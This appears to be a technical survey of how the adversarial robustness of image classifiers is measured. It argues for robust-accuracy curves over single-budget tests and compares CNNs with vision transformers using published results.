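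Training with larger perturbation budgets can also change a network's internal representations more. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) compared the original CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to fine-tuned versions. CKA, a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, fell most in blocks 4 to 8, especially for versions trained with larger budgets.

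Robust networks may also resemble one another more than standard networks do, even when their architectures differ. Testing this requires care because features often occur together. If one network detects cats by their ears and another by their tails, both respond to the same photographs, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives them a high similarity score.

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid this by image inversion, which alters a picture of, say, a toucan until one network represents it like a cat. If that network relies on tails, the toucan should acquire a cat's tail but not its ears, and a second network that relies on ears will not represent the altered picture like a cat. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) reports an average CKA of 0.67 between nine standard architectures on ordinary ImageNet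 pictures, and much lower values on inverted ones. Similarity on inverted pictures rose as the networks became more robust.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, found a similar convergence between adversarially trained ResNets and VGG networks on CIFAR-10. However, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, showed that the convergence on ordinary pictures depends on the data set. They used four similarity measures and ℓ2 training budgets from 0 to 3 (0 to 1 for CIFAR-10). On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, representations of ordinary pictures became more similar as the training budget grew. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend. For inverted pictures, similarity rose with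 the budget on all three data sets.

Robust networks agreed on fewer labels as the training budget grew, even where their representations converged. At a budget of 3 on ImageNet, three of the four similarity measures were higher for pictures on which two networks disagreed than for pictures on which they agreed.

Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement between networks to the last layer. When they replaced that layer with a newly trained linear classifier and left the rest of each network unchanged, the networks agreed more often but lost some accuracy and robustness. Two networks can therefore have very similar representations just before the last layer and still label the same image differently.

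## Robust accuracy as a curve

Papers usually summarise a classifier's robustness by its robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget. The ranking of two classifiers can reverse when the budget changes from 4 grey levels to 8, even if both tests are carried out without error. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget shows where the ranking changes, which is lost if the plot is condensed into a single number.

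### From distances to a curve

A picture withstands every attack within a budget ε if its minimal adversarial distance is greater than ε. With N pictures and distances d₁ to d_N, the robustness curve is

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[d_i>\epsilon]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A picture that the classifier gets wrong without any attack has a distance of zero. The curve therefore starts at the accuracy on clean pictures, and from there it can only fall or stay level.

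Each picture adds a strip of height 1/N to the plot, running from zero to that picture's distance. The area of the strip is d_i/N, so the area under the whole curve is the mean distance:

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

In a hypothetical example with four pictures, classifier A has distances of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and classifier B has distances of 1, 1, 4 and 4.

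| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 2 | 2.5 |

A's robust accuracy is 50 points higher than B's at a budget of 1.5 and 50 points lower at 3. B has the larger area under its curve because, compared with A, it gains more area from its two sturdy pictures than it loses from its two fragile ones.

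Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves to replace tests at a single perturbation size. They plotted the share of errors instead of the share of correct answers, so their curves rise as the perturbation grows. They also defined a margin curve, which plots the share of pictures whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was right. Margin curves remove clean accuracy from the comparison, but a classifier that gives every picture the same label has a perfect margin curve because its labels never change.

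For deep networks the distances come from attacks, so a measured curve lies on the true one or above it.

### Curves can cross anywhere

Two robust accuracy curves can cross any finite number of times. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of perturbation budgets with no value in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other.

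A small example, in which each "picture" is a single number, shows the idea of the proof. One classifier has its boundary at −10, and the other has its boundary at +10. Four points of the first class lie to the left of −10, two of them 1.5 away from it and two 3.5 away. Three points of the second class lie to the right of +10, one of them 0.5 away from it and two 2.5 away. No points lie between the boundaries, so both classifiers label all seven correctly. At small budgets, an attacker can fool the first classifier only on the left-hand points and the second only on the right-hand ones.

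| Budget | Errors with the boundary at −10 | Errors with the boundary at +10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

The two classifiers swap the lead in robust accuracy at every step, and more points would produce more swaps. Both have perfect clean accuracy, so comparing their clean accuracy would not reveal these swaps.

Two classifiers' robust accuracy curves can cross under one norm but not under another. Göpfert and colleagues showed that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally. The amount depends on the classifier's weights, so it can differ between two classifiers. Suppose one has weights (1, 0) and the other (1, 1), both with a constant term of zero, and consider two pictures with pixel values (1, 0.6) and (3, 1), ignoring the usual limits on pixel values.

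| Norm | Distances for weights (1, 0) | Distances for weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 and 3 | 0.8 and 2 |
| ℓ2 | 1 and 3 | 1.13 and 2.83 |

Under ℓ∞ the first classifier is never behind. Under ℓ2 it is behind at a budget of 1.1 and ahead at 2.9.

When the decision boundary is curved, even the shape of one classifier's curve can depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabolic boundary, each at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. Under ℓ2, the error rises from 0 to 100% at a single perturbation budget, while under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ it rises in several steps.

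At the same numerical budget ε, robustness is always hardest to achieve under ℓ∞, because an ℓ∞ limit permits every perturbation that an ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit does. Robustness under ℓ∞ therefore guarantees robustness under the other two norms at the same ε, but this is rarely useful for photographs. To cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in ℓ2, a classifier would have to withstand 0.5 in ℓ∞, which is enough for an attacker to turn every picture solid grey.

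### What tests at one budget have missed

A theorem about synthetic data doesn't show that real networks behave this way. Risse and colleagues tested small CNNs, each with two convolutional layers, on the full CIFAR-10 test set. They included standard training, adversarial training, KW and MMR. KW, named after Kolter and Wong, trains on a provable upper bound for the worst-case loss. MMR pushes the boundaries between labels away from the training images, and its variant MMR-UNIV is meant to work for all ℓp norms. The table gives the error rate under PGD, which is one minus robust accuracy.

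| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only 0.01, behind MMR-UNIV, and a slightly stronger attack could reverse that order. The switch between adversarial training and KW is much more reliable, because adversarial training leads by 5 points at 1/255 and trails by 19 at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use, so someone promoting either method could have chosen an accepted budget at which it beats the other.

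Which network is more robust can also depend on the norm. A network trained with MMR and adversarial training for an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 was more robust than MMR-UNIV at 2/255 in ℓ∞, but less robust at 0.1 in ℓ2, the budget it was trained for. The corresponding network trained for ℓ∞ was more robust than either under both norms.

The curves also showed a change in slope that testing at a single budget would have missed. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, the robustness of networks trained with MMR and adversarial training began to fall at a different rate around 0.1, the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the boundaries only just past that threshold. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar but sharper drop in their digit network.

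Few researchers looked at whole curves. Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve used one threshold, five used several, and five covered a wide range. Three of the last five studied randomised smoothing, a defence that produces a distance for every picture anyway.

Testing at a single budget is still common. RobustBench ranks classifiers on its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its stated reason for starting with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms is their popularity in the literature. According to Liang and colleagues, its designers justify the budget by saying that the true label should stay the same for every picture within it. Liang and colleagues object that the same argument would support many other values. The argument sets only an upper limit, since any smaller budget would also satisfy it.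 *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, a September 2026 paper on comparing the internal workings of networks, ran all its budgeted attacks at 8/255. It lists this as a limitation and calls a sweep the most informative check missing from its design.

Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at a budget of zero, so the curve also shows the well-known conflict between accuracy and robustness. Standard training usually gives higher accuracy at zero, while adversarial training usually gives higher accuracy at common attack budgets. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that each network may be most robust at a different budget. The conflict remains, since no single network has both advantages, but the two curves cross in nearly every comparison of standard and adversarial training.

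### Thirty defences under four norms

Scionis and colleagues published the largest recent comparison of whole curves in July 2026. They attacked 20 published robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, each on 1,000 pictures under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They used only minimum-norm attacks, so each run gave a whole curve.

As in *AttackBench*, the reference for each picture x is the smallest distance that any attack a in the pool 𝒜 found:

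$$d_{a^*}(x)=\min_{a\in\mathcal A} d_a(x)$$

The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest curve that the pool can produce for that classifier.

How close a single attack comes to the frontier is the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which also comes from *AttackBench*. It uses the area under each curve, up to the budget ε_min at which the frontier reaches zero:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-\mathrm{Area}_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-\mathrm{Area}_{a^*}}$$

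The product ρ(0) × ε_min is the area that would remain if the attack never lowered accuracy. For model B, with true distances of 1, 1, 4 and 4, this is 4, and the frontier leaves an area of 2.5. An attack that finds distances of 1, 2, 4 and 5 leaves 2.75, because the range ends at 4 and the 5 therefore counts as 4. Its AOI is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 1.25/1.5, or 83%.

Running every attack in full takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller combinations of attacks, limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. They tested these on 13 classifiers they had held back. The largest combination's AOI matched or exceeded AutoAttack's on all 13 under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The comparison may be slightly unfair to AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget at a time, the researchers ran it at ten budgets per classifier and joined the results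 with straight lines to get a curve. Where the true curve dips below a line, the line overstates robust accuracy and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

To rank classifiers, they turn the procedure round. For each picture they take the largest distance that any classifier in the collection ℳ achieved:

$$d_{\mathrm{def}}(x)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M} d(x;f),\qquad \mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\mathrm{Area}(f)}{\mathrm{Area}_{\mathrm{def}}}$$

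The first formula gives the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary classifier that matches the most robust real classifier on each picture. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is a classifier's area divided by the frontier's area. If A and B are the only classifiers in the collection, and their distances are for the same four pictures in the same order, the frontier has distances of 2, 2, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3. A then has a DOI of 2/3, or 67%, and B has a DOI of 2.5/3, or 83%.

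Rankings at a single budget turned out to be unstable. Using AutoAttack at ten budgets, Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five ranks under ℓ2. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved by at least two. The area can also give a different order from the usual budget. These are the five ImageNet classifiers with the highest DOI under ℓ∞, with accuracies from the 12,000-query attacks:

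| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | DOI |
|---|---|---|
| I9 (Singh) | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| I10 (Singh) | 53.1% | 82.0% |
| I4 (Singh) | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| I3 (Rodriguez-Munoz) | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| I1 (Chen) | 45.3% | 74.1% |

I3 is the most accurate of the ten classifiers at a perturbation size of 4/255, but it ranks only fourth by the area under its accuracy curve (DOI). It is 2.8 points more accurate than I4 at 4/255, yet its DOI is 4.5 points lower, so the two curves must cross. I1 is almost 9 points less accurate than I3 at 4/255 but has nearly the same DOI.

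Scionis and colleagues describe I1 and I3 as the only pair they saw whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual budget, but their figures imply other crossings. At 4/255, I4 lies between I3 and I1, and at some larger budget I1 overtakes I3. By then, I4 must have overtaken I3 or fallen below I1, so its curve crosses at least one of theirs. The same reasoning applies to I9 and I10.

Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the contrast is even greater for two classifiers labelled C9 and C19. At the usual budget of 0.5, C9, which was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, has a robust accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 70.3% for C19. Measured by the area under the curve, C9 is slightly ahead, at 60.4% to 59.5%.

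Comparing classifiers by the area under the curve does not require choosing a perturbation budget, but it still requires choosing a norm, and the ranking depends on that choice. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers, C6, which was adversarially trained under ℓ∞, has the highest DOI under that norm but only the sixteenth highest under ℓ2. C8, trained under ℓ1, ranks first under ℓ1, third under ℓ0 and ℓ2, and sixteenth under ℓ∞.

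### What the area hides

The area under a curve depends on where the measurement stops. If the plot for models A and B ends at a budget of 2, A has the larger area, by 2 to 1.5. If it ends at 3, they tie at 2. B has the larger area only if the plot extends beyond 3. Scionis and colleagues avoid this dependence by measuring until the defence frontier reaches zero, which includes every distance in full. But some of those distances may be so large that an attacker could change what the picture shows, and then keeping the original label is no longer desirable. Stopping earlier would avoid that problem but would again require choosing a budget.

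The DOI also depends on the collection of classifiers. Adding a classifier can change the scores of the others but not their order. Suppose a model C, with distances of 8, 1, 1 and 1, joins A and B. The frontier's mean rises from 3 to 4.5, and the scores of A and B fall from 67% and 83% to 44% and 56%. B still ranks above A because the DOI divides every classifier's area by the same number, so ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by mean distance. A DOI of 80% doesn't mean that a classifier withstands 80% of attacks. Scores are comparable only within one collection, which is why Scionis and colleagues have released their collection.

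In model C, a single picture raises the mean distance to 2.75, the highest of the three models, though the other three pictures are as fragile as the weakest pictures of B. Real data can be skewed in the same way. Liang and colleagues estimated ℓ1 distances for 88 CIFAR-10 pictures on an adversarially trained network and found a mean of 12.0 but a median of 7.3. At least half of the pictures therefore fail well below the customary ℓ1 budget of 12, even though the mean distance equals that budget.

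Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, make the most thorough case against such averages. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If a share p of the copies gets that label and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

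can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The average certified radius is the mean of R over the test pictures, with zero for those the classifier gets wrong. It is the area under a curve of guaranteed robustness, much as the mean distance is the area under a measured one.

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same label can have an arbitrarily large average radius, given enough noisy copies. They illustrate this by comparing two classifiers on two equally common classes, with σ = 1. The first always gives the same label, so it is right on half the pictures, while the second correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every picture.

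| Noisy copies per picture | Always the same label | 90% right on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the number of copies increases, the useless classifier is ahead, then behind, then ahead for good. The number of copies affects only how precisely one can estimate p, so the ranking of the classifiers should not depend on it.

Easy pictures also dominate the average radius. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one picture adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Sun and colleagues found that published training methods with better averages achieved them by improving on easy pictures while getting worse on hard ones. They then dropped hard pictures from training, gave extra weight to easy ones, and reached the best average radius yet on CIFAR-10. They recommend replacing the average with the distribution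 of p over the pictures, which for a fixed σ amounts to showing the whole curve.

Their formulas concern certificates, but the main objection also applies to measured distances. On CIFAR-10, a program that labels every picture "cat" is right about 10% of the time, and no attack can change that. Even with the ℓ∞ distance capped at the full pixel range of 1, its mean distance is 0.1, higher than the mean of about 0.03 that Liang and colleagues measured for their adversarially trained network. The program's low clean accuracy reveals the problem, but a network that is extremely stable on a tenth of its pictures and mediocre on the rest would be harder to spot from the area alone.

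A single budget can also be the right choice. Suppose a hospital's archive raises an alarm whenever a scan differs from its backup by more than 2 grey levels at any point. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has a budget of 2, so the classifier's accuracy at 8 is irrelevant. Robust accuracy at 2 is the right figure to use here, because the area under the curve would mix in budgets that don't matter. Scionis and colleagues say of their own measure that the area doesn't show whether a classifier is more robust at small perturbations or at large ones, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

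Another argument for the single budget is that it takes less computing. Risse and colleagues warn that curves for large networks and data sets take a great deal of it. At 12,000 queries per picture, 1,000 pictures need up to 12 million queries for each network and norm. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack at one budget needed at most about 7,600 queries per picture, and fewer than 200 for the weakest classifiers, because it stops attacking a picture once it has fooled the network.

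### The two ends of the curve

At a large enough perturbation budget, every ordinary classifier has a robust accuracy at or near 0%, so the metric no longer distinguishes them. The CIFAR-10 classifiers C14, C15 and C16 all have a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255 in ℓ∞, but their DOI scores are 1.3%, 10.3% and 13.5%. The perturbations that fool C16 are therefore about ten times as large on average as those that fool C14. C16, which was trained against attacks on a few pixels, also has the highest DOI of all 20 classifiers under ℓ0.

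At very small budgets, the attack changes very few predictions, so all the curves are still close to clean accuracy. If two classifiers score 90% and 85% there, most of the difference was probably present before the attack. A sweep is informative mainly between very small and very large budgets, and the useful range differs greatly between networks. The standard network tested by Risse and colleagues already had an error rate of 60% at 1/255 and 99% at 4/255, so comparing it with another standard network would require budgets of around one grey level or less.

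These extremes make the rank changes harder to interpret. If ten classifiers each classify between zero and five of 1,000 attacked pictures correctly, one picture can move a classifier by several places. Counting ranks doesn't distinguish such a move from one caused by a gap of ten percentage points. An unknown number of the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers that moved by five ranks or more may therefore differ little in accuracy from those they passed, but the gaps between C9 and C19 and between KW and adversarial training are far too large to dismiss this way.

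Differences in clean accuracy also complicate comparisons in the middle of the curve. Suppose one classifier has 80% clean accuracy and 40% at some perturbation budget, and another has 60% and 36%. The first is right more often under attack, but the second keeps 60% of its correct answers, compared with 50% for the first. Papers report both kinds of measure, often under names such as "robust accuracy" and "attack success rate".

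Unadjusted accuracy is usually what matters to someone who will use the classifier. Dividing by clean accuracy is better for studying how attacks work, but it favours a classifier that gets only the easy pictures right before any attack, since those tend to be the hardest to attack. Comparing two classifiers on the pictures that both label correctly avoids most of this bias.

The mean distance combines both effects:

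$$\text{mean distance}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{mean distance of correctly classified pictures}$$

A classifier with 80% clean accuracy, whose correctly classified pictures are on average 1.0 from their nearest adversarial examples, has an area of 0.80 under its robust accuracy curve. One with 60% clean accuracy and an average distance of 1.4 has an area of 0.84. Because a less accurate classifier can have the larger area, clean accuracy should be reported alongside the area.

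### How much is chance

A test on 1,000 pictures is a sample, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different curve. If the true robust accuracy is p and the test has n pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 50% and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the measured value will lie within about 3 points of the true one in 95% of samples. The standard error is 5 points with 100 pictures and half a point with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. It also shrinks towards the ends of the curve, and is 0.7 points at p = 5% with 1,000 pictures.

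The gap of 0.1 points between I3 and I9 at 4/255 is a single picture, too little to rank I3 above I9. The gap of 2.8 points between I3 and I4 is harder to judge. Both classifiers were tested on the same pictures, so the standard error of the difference depends on how many pictures exactly one of them withstood. If there were 100 such pictures, the standard error is about 1 point and the gap is convincing, but if there were 300, it is about 1.7 points and the gap is doubtful. On separate samples, it would be 2.2 points, and the gap could easily be luck. The published totals don't include the number of such pictures, though anyone with the distances for each picture could count them.

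Using the same pictures at every budget also has a drawback. If the sample happens to contain many easy pictures, the whole curve is too high. A classifier's 2-point lead at ten neighbouring budgets is therefore weaker evidence than the same lead in ten independent tests.

For the area, the standard error is the standard deviation of the distances divided by √n. The ℓ1 distances that Liang and colleagues measured had a standard deviation of 11.5 over 88 pictures, which gives a standard error of 1.2 on a mean of 12.0. The choice of attack made a larger difference: FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, gave a mean of 13.9 for the same network and pictures. Using more pictures doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of attack. These formulas also don't cover random variation between training runs. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, would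 have a somewhat different curve, so a claim about the design needs several networks of each kind.

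## Comparing CNNs and vision transformers across perturbation sizes

Shao and colleagues attacked a ViT and a ResNet that both label 77.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the ViT kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet kept 13.2%. From results like these, they conclude that ViTs are more robust than CNNs. The step from two networks to two architectures is justified only if:

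- differences in training did not cause the gap
- the attack came equally close to the smallest successful perturbation on both networks
- the budget allowed the same change to the picture in both cases
- the order is the same at other budgets
- the order is the same under other norms.

Studies from 2021 to 2024 give reasons to doubt all of these assumptions. ViTs may still have some advantage, but the evidence for it covers a much narrower range of perturbations than the conclusion does.

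### The case for transformers

Shao and colleagues tested published networks on 1,000 pictures. The table includes Swin, the transformer with local windows, and ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows design choices from transformers, such as larger filters and a first layer that cuts the picture into patches.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
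| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |

The two plain ViTs lead clearly at 0.001 and narrowly at 0.003. At 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels, they fall to 0.5% and 0.6%, so nearly all of their advantage is at perturbation sizes of about one grey level or less.

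More training data alone doesn't explain the ViTs' lead. The ViTs had been pretrained on 14 million images, more than the CNNs they were compared with. But Shao and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images, and its accuracy was only 8.1% at a perturbation size of 0.001.

They also computed certificates, which don't depend on how good an attack is. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. These certificates apply to a larger system, in which a second network removes noise from many noisy copies of the picture before the classifier labels them. The ViT correctly classified 64.8% of the denoised pictures and the ResNet 47.8%, so much of the gap in their certified accuracy may come from how well each network classifies denoised pictures.

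Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also favour transformers in their abstract, but their detailed results are mixed. They attacked ten networks using only pictures that all ten label correctly, so differences in clean accuracy don't affect the comparison. Under PGD at 1/255, ViT-S/16 was the most robust. The two ResNets were about as robust as ViT-L/16 and two hybrids, and more robust than ViT-B/16. At 4/255, every network had an error rate between 98.4% and 100%. The two ResNets had the lowest rates, but this ranking means little because it depends on only the last 1% or 2% of pictures.

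The best evidence that transformers are more robust than CNNs comes from *Robust ART*. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures with the same data preparation, learning-rate schedule and maximum number of passes through the data. The five most robust under AutoAttack were all transformers. Swin transformers, which behaved more like CNNs, were not among them.

This training still differed between the two families. Tang and colleagues used different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), AdamW for transformers and SGD for CNNs, because transformers fail to train with SGD in this setting. The shared recipe also suited CNNs better. ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 76.3% with it, while ViT-B/16 reached only 66.6%, compared with 75.1% under a recipe designed for ViTs.

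The robustness score, which is one minus the attack success rate, may also favour the less accurate network, because it probably excludes images that the network misclassified before the attack. One adversarially trained ViT scores 75.8% with a clean accuracy of 74.7%, and no network can be right more often under attack than without one. If the score does exclude those images, ViT-B/16's 22.3% at the smallest budgets corresponds to about 15% of all images.

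### The high-frequency explanation

A picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies are fine details that change from pixel to pixel. Shao and colleagues propose that CNNs are less robust than vision transformers because CNNs learn high-frequency patterns that correlate with labels but mean little to people.

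To test this, they computed an ordinary PGD perturbation, kept only some of its frequencies and added the rest back to the picture:

$$x_{\text{filtered}}=x+\mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{PGD}}-x)\odot M\big)$$

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) gives the strength of each frequency, and the mask M sets the unwanted ones to zero. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels:

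| Network | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-B/16 fed with ResNet features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |

The low-frequency part of the perturbation harms the plain ViT and the ResNet about equally, but the high-frequency part harms the ResNet far more. Of the two hybrids, one puts a ResNet before the transformer layers and the other (T2T-ViT) starts by merging neighbouring tokens. Both are about as sensitive to high frequencies as the ResNet.

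The test is limited, though, because it filters an attack designed to work as a whole, and what remains can be far from the worst perturbation within its own frequencies. For the ResNet, accuracy under the low-frequency part rose from 59.0% at a budget of 0.01 to 61.5% at 0.1, but a proper attack could not become weaker with ten times the budget. The masks also leave out about a quarter of all frequencies, those that are low in one direction and high in the other.

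Some of Aldahdooh's results fit Shao's explanation. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and compressing images attacked at 4/255 reduced ResNet-50's error rate from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 99.5% to 90.2%. When the attack took the compression into account, the error rates were 85.4% for ResNet-50 and 94.8% for ViT-B/16. However, Aldahdooh and colleagues also found that the perturbations for ResNet-50 were concentrated in low frequencies, while those for ViTs were spread over all frequencies. This is nearly the opposite of what Shao's explanation would predict.

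Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, suggest another cause. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it detects a pattern wherever it appears, and an attacker can repeat a harmful pattern across the picture. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks to tell apart two pictures, one of a vertical stripe and one of a horizontal stripe. The attack on the CNN drew stripes all over the picture, while the attack on a fully connected network drew mainly one stripe in the centre.

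The smallest ℓ2 perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack found were 12.6 for the CNN, 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT. DDN, another minimum-norm attack, needed 60.0 for the ViT, which overstates the ViT's robustness because a perturbation of 27.8 was enough. The task has only two pictures, so it can illustrate the mechanism but can't show how much it matters on photographs.

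### The case for parity

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies had compared small CNNs with much larger transformers that were trained differently. They chose DeiT-S, with about 22 million weights, and ResNet-50, with about 25 million, and trained each for 100 passes through ImageNet. The two models had almost the same accuracy on unperturbed images, 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

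Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, the transformer DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and the CNN ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. With 50,000 test images, the standard error of that difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, so sampling error doesn't explain the transformer's lead. But 0.001 is a quarter of a grey level, so rounding the image to 8 bits would erase the attack. At 4/255, both networks had 0% accuracy. Bai and colleagues tested no sizes in between, where an attack might survive rounding without reducing both networks to 0%.

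The 4.3-point lead in Bai's comparison is also small compared with the effect of training. Shao and colleagues tested a published DeiT-S that had learned partly from a CNN teacher. Under the same attack at the same budget, it kept 43.1%, which is 21 points more than Bai's DeiT-S. Training made a similar difference for ViT-B/16, which kept 39.8% with its usual training and 59.8% with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

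Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, and again no recipe suited both. DeiT-S reached about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack, because its usual data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of training pictures) made the attacked pictures too hard to learn. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised this to about 44%. Giving DeiT-S the CNN's recipe lowered its accuracy under a 100-step attack by 8.4 points. When the ResNet was given parts of DeiT-S's recipe, AdamW made training collapse and strong augmentation made training unstable.

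One transformer component, the GELU activation function, did carry over to the CNN. CNNs usually use ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input, so its slope changes smoothly. Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in the ResNet, expecting smoother gradients to improve adversarial training.

| Network, trained and tested at 4/255 | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
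|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The change added 9.1 points under AutoAttack and closed the gap, so a network without self-attention can match the robustness of DeiT-S at 4/255.

This is the cleanest comparison of the two families, but the networks were trained with different augmentation and optimisers. Training and testing also used the same single budget, so the accuracies might differ more at 2/255 or 8/255. The near-perfect tie (35.51% and 35.50%) is partly luck, since retraining either network would probably change its accuracy by more than 0.01 percentage points.

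In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) also found no clear winner when they compared ViT and Swin with ConvNeXt and an improved ResNet called BiT, using each family's best training recipe. In one test, they replaced the background of a photograph with one from the same class or a random class. Accuracy was lower with the random background than with the same-class one, by 2.9 points for ConvNeXt-XL, 4.0 for ViT-L/16 and 4.5 for Swin-B.

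In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to find the label. When Pinto and colleagues randomised the digit, the accuracy of nearly all networks of both families fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while randomising the photograph changed almost nothing. The ViTs had therefore learned the same shortcut as the CNNs, relying on the digit even though self-attention can draw on the whole picture. Randomising part of a picture doesn't require computing a gradient, so these results can't be used to rank the two families at any perturbation budget. They are still a reason not to credit self-attention automatically when a transformer does well.

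### Attacks that work less well on transformers

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, so a comparison is unfair if the bound is looser for one network than for the other. In Shao's results at a perturbation size of 0.001, Swin-S leads ResNet50-32x4d by 40.0% to 28.2% under PGD but trails it by 7.9% to 13.2% under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. The PGD figures are therefore too high by at least 32 points for Swin-S and at least 15 for the ResNet.

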